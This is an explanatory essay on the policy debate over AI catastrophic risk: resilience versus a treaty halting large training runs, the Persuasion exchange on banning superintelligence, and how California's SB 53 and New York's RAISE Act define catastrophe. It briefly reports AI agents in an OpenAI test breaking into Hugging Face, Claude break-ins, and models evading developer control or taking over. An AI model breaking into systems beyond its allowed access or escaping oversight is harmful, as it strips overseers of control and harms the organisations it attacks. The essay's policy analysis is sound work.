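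Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will spread no matter what governments do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a criminal can use AI to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. His request for a persuasive email often looks the same as a salesman's, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training instead of the model. Against bioweapons, they would control dangerous materials and equipment.

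Narayanan and Kapoor prefer rules for particular uses of AI to rules for AI in general. With self-driving cars, regulators could revoke a company's licence, and safety helped decide which companies succeeded. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this approach worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Liability has the same weakness, and they warn that fear of lawsuits can also discourage useful products. They still think liability suits AI better than trying to identify every risk in advance.

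They describe most of their programme as "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, more technical experts in government and legal protection for independent researchers. But they also favour releasing powerful models openly and having several competing regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

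### How each remedy could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would make everyone depend on the same models. A flaw in one would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one, the restrictions would fail and society would have neglected its other defences.

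The first objection applies better to a licensing scheme than to MIRI's treaty, which would stop the leading companies too. The second is a serious problem for the treaty, because a way to build powerful AI with few chips would defeat most of its monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is one reason they want to restrict research.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite past US restrictions on exporting encryption software as a warning. The government argued that encryption would help criminals, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations loosened the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on AI would keep growing, because each new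 model would give governments a reason to demand more power.

Scher and colleagues reply that resilience fails when attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, as it may with biological weapons. Even if defenders eventually win, attackers may be able to do enormous damage first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might give hackers such an advantage for a time, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They still think governments should focus on strengthening those defences, because restricting access to the best models would gain a few months at most.

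The sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that may turn out not to exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled that out. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can give such risks a low priority. The asteroid example is reassuring partly because astronomers had seven years to keep measuring, whereas nobody knows how long AI researchers have.

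Each side accuses the other of concentrating power. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments and a few companies controlling a technology everyone needs. Scher and colleagues think that without a halt, one to ten people could control an obedient superintelligence.

### Can governments ban what doesn't exist?

In the summer of 2026, the magazine Persuasion published an exchange about banning superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country would benefit from a technology able to overpower its own security forces. He thinks governments could enforce a ban because few companies can supply what advanced AI requires. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The largest data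 centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites.

Miotti compares his treaty to the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and notes that nobody has used one in war since 1945. But that effort didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb, and the world has survived that. On Miotti's view of the danger, a treaty on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

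Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, objected to a ban on superintelligence in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, under the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." He also argued that a ban would be impractical. No test can tell a superintelligent system from an existing one, or identify which research leads to superintelligence, so a government would have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale. He thought satellites wouldn't help much with enforcement, because a data centre might be processing shopping orders or running video calls.

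Governments can ban things that don't exist yet. Many countries forbid human cloning, although nobody is known to have done it. But legislators can define a human clone, which they can't yet do for superintelligence. Treaty drafters avoid this problem by banning something measurable, just as a speed limit forbids driving above a certain speed without defining dangerous driving. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations works this way, and Miotti (2023) had already proposed a limit on computing power in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

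Such a limit is only a rough guide to danger, and Kaplan is largely right about what enforcing it would involve. Scher and colleagues want to stop much of the research, and they want inspectors inside data centres because outsiders can't see what the chips are doing. Kaplan is wrong that existing models would have to be removed, at least under their draft. But the longer governments wait, the more likely one of those models will already be dangerous, and then governments would also have to control its use.

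People who reject the extinction argument don't all want the same policies. Kaplan proposes regulating what people do with AI and using good AI against bad. He points out that a system able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine, and asks whether a ban should prevent both. But he also wants experts independent of the industry to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. That goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose requiring licences to build or distribute powerful AI.

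### Harm from the pursuit itself

Newport doubts that superintelligence is possible, but thinks trying to build it makes companies reckless. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is the OpenAI test in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed restrictions from the agents and contained them poorly. Newport compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest.

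Kaplan, by contrast, sees no evidence in the incident that the model had goals of its own, since it completed its assigned task and reported the results. He may be right, but Newport's criticism doesn't depend on the model's goals, because a company can be negligent even if its software does exactly what someone asked.

Newport wants governments to intervene because he no longer expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reform themselves. He thinks this would leave most AI research unharmed, since the systems that predict protein structures or drive cars have little to do with large language models. He doesn't say what the intervention should be, but he would apparently be satisfied if the companies made useful products and followed ordinary safety rules in their experiments. MIRI could support the same rules but would not consider them enough, because a company that followed them could still build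 a superintelligence.

### Texts that opponents wrote or signed together

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. The article grew out of a workshop where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

The five agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. All five consider it dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret, though Narayanan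 and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence.

Their agreement depends partly on how soon they expect "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it won't be one if strong AGI arrives and spreads within a decade. In 2025 they expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to make scientific discoveries independently. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that forecast look much too cautious, so the two camps may have less time than they thought before their policies diverge.

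A much larger group signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of weakening its safety pledges and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

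They include Pinker, Tegmark, Soares, Miotti and Torres, as well as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who advocates faster AI development. People with such different views can all sign because the statement doesn't say whether Anthropic's warnings are true. Signatories can object to the race because they believe the warnings, or object to a company using warnings they think are nonsense to look responsible. The signatures show wide distrust of one company, but the statement proposes no law, and its signatories would probably split over a call for a halt.

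### How lawmakers define a catastrophe

Laws can't leave their terms this open. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the scale of the harm as one of four alternatives, but the law requires both harm on that scale and one of the three kinds of model behavior.

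Both human extinction and an incident that injured 51 people could meet this definition, and the law doesn't require stronger precautions against extinction. The definition also excludes some of the futures that frighten people most. It would not cover an AI takeover that hurt no one and damaged nothing. Gradual disempowerment would not count either, because it involves no single incident.

Most present harms fall outside the definition too. A biased loan model could treat a million applicants unfairly without physically injuring any of them. If a chatbot encouraged sixty people to kill themselves over a year, those would be separate incidents. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include much of the surveillance and military use that AI ethics researchers worry about.

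New York's RAISE Act at first set a different test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the 2025 version of the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would fail that test, though it might count as a "foreseeable and material risk" in California. New York later amended the bill. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

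California's law also relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The Claude break-ins of 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified, because no one was injured and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive it. The law doesn't forbid building a superintelligence. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

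### Which measures divide them

The two sides can support several of the same measures for different reasons.

| Measure | If a superintelligence might kill everyone | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Support: outsiders may discover a dangerous project in time | Support: regulators learn how AI fails in practice |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Support: a misaligned system has less power | Support: an unreliable system does less damage |
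| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and bioweapons | Support, but insufficient | Support as a main defence |
| Open release of powerful models | Oppose: nobody can recall them | Support with caution: more people can study them and use them for defence |
| A ban on large training runs and related research | Support | Oppose |

The two sides agree on the first three rows, but this has produced few laws. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May 2026 that there had been no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers, even though both camps want all three. The plan from Scher and colleagues also begins with transparency and measures to build trust between countries, so both sides could support its first steps without agreeing on the last.

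The last two rows are much harder to reconcile. A government can't encourage companies to release more powerful models while forbidding them to train any. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a compromise to work here, because measures that protect people from a superintelligence may expose them to ordinary misuse, and vice versa.

The two sides could agree in advance on what evidence would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should be ready to change course, and they are working with the *AI 2027* team on ways to tell early which future is coming. But Scher and colleagues think that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and that a halt must come before anyone trains one. If they are right, any warning clear enough to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor might come too late.
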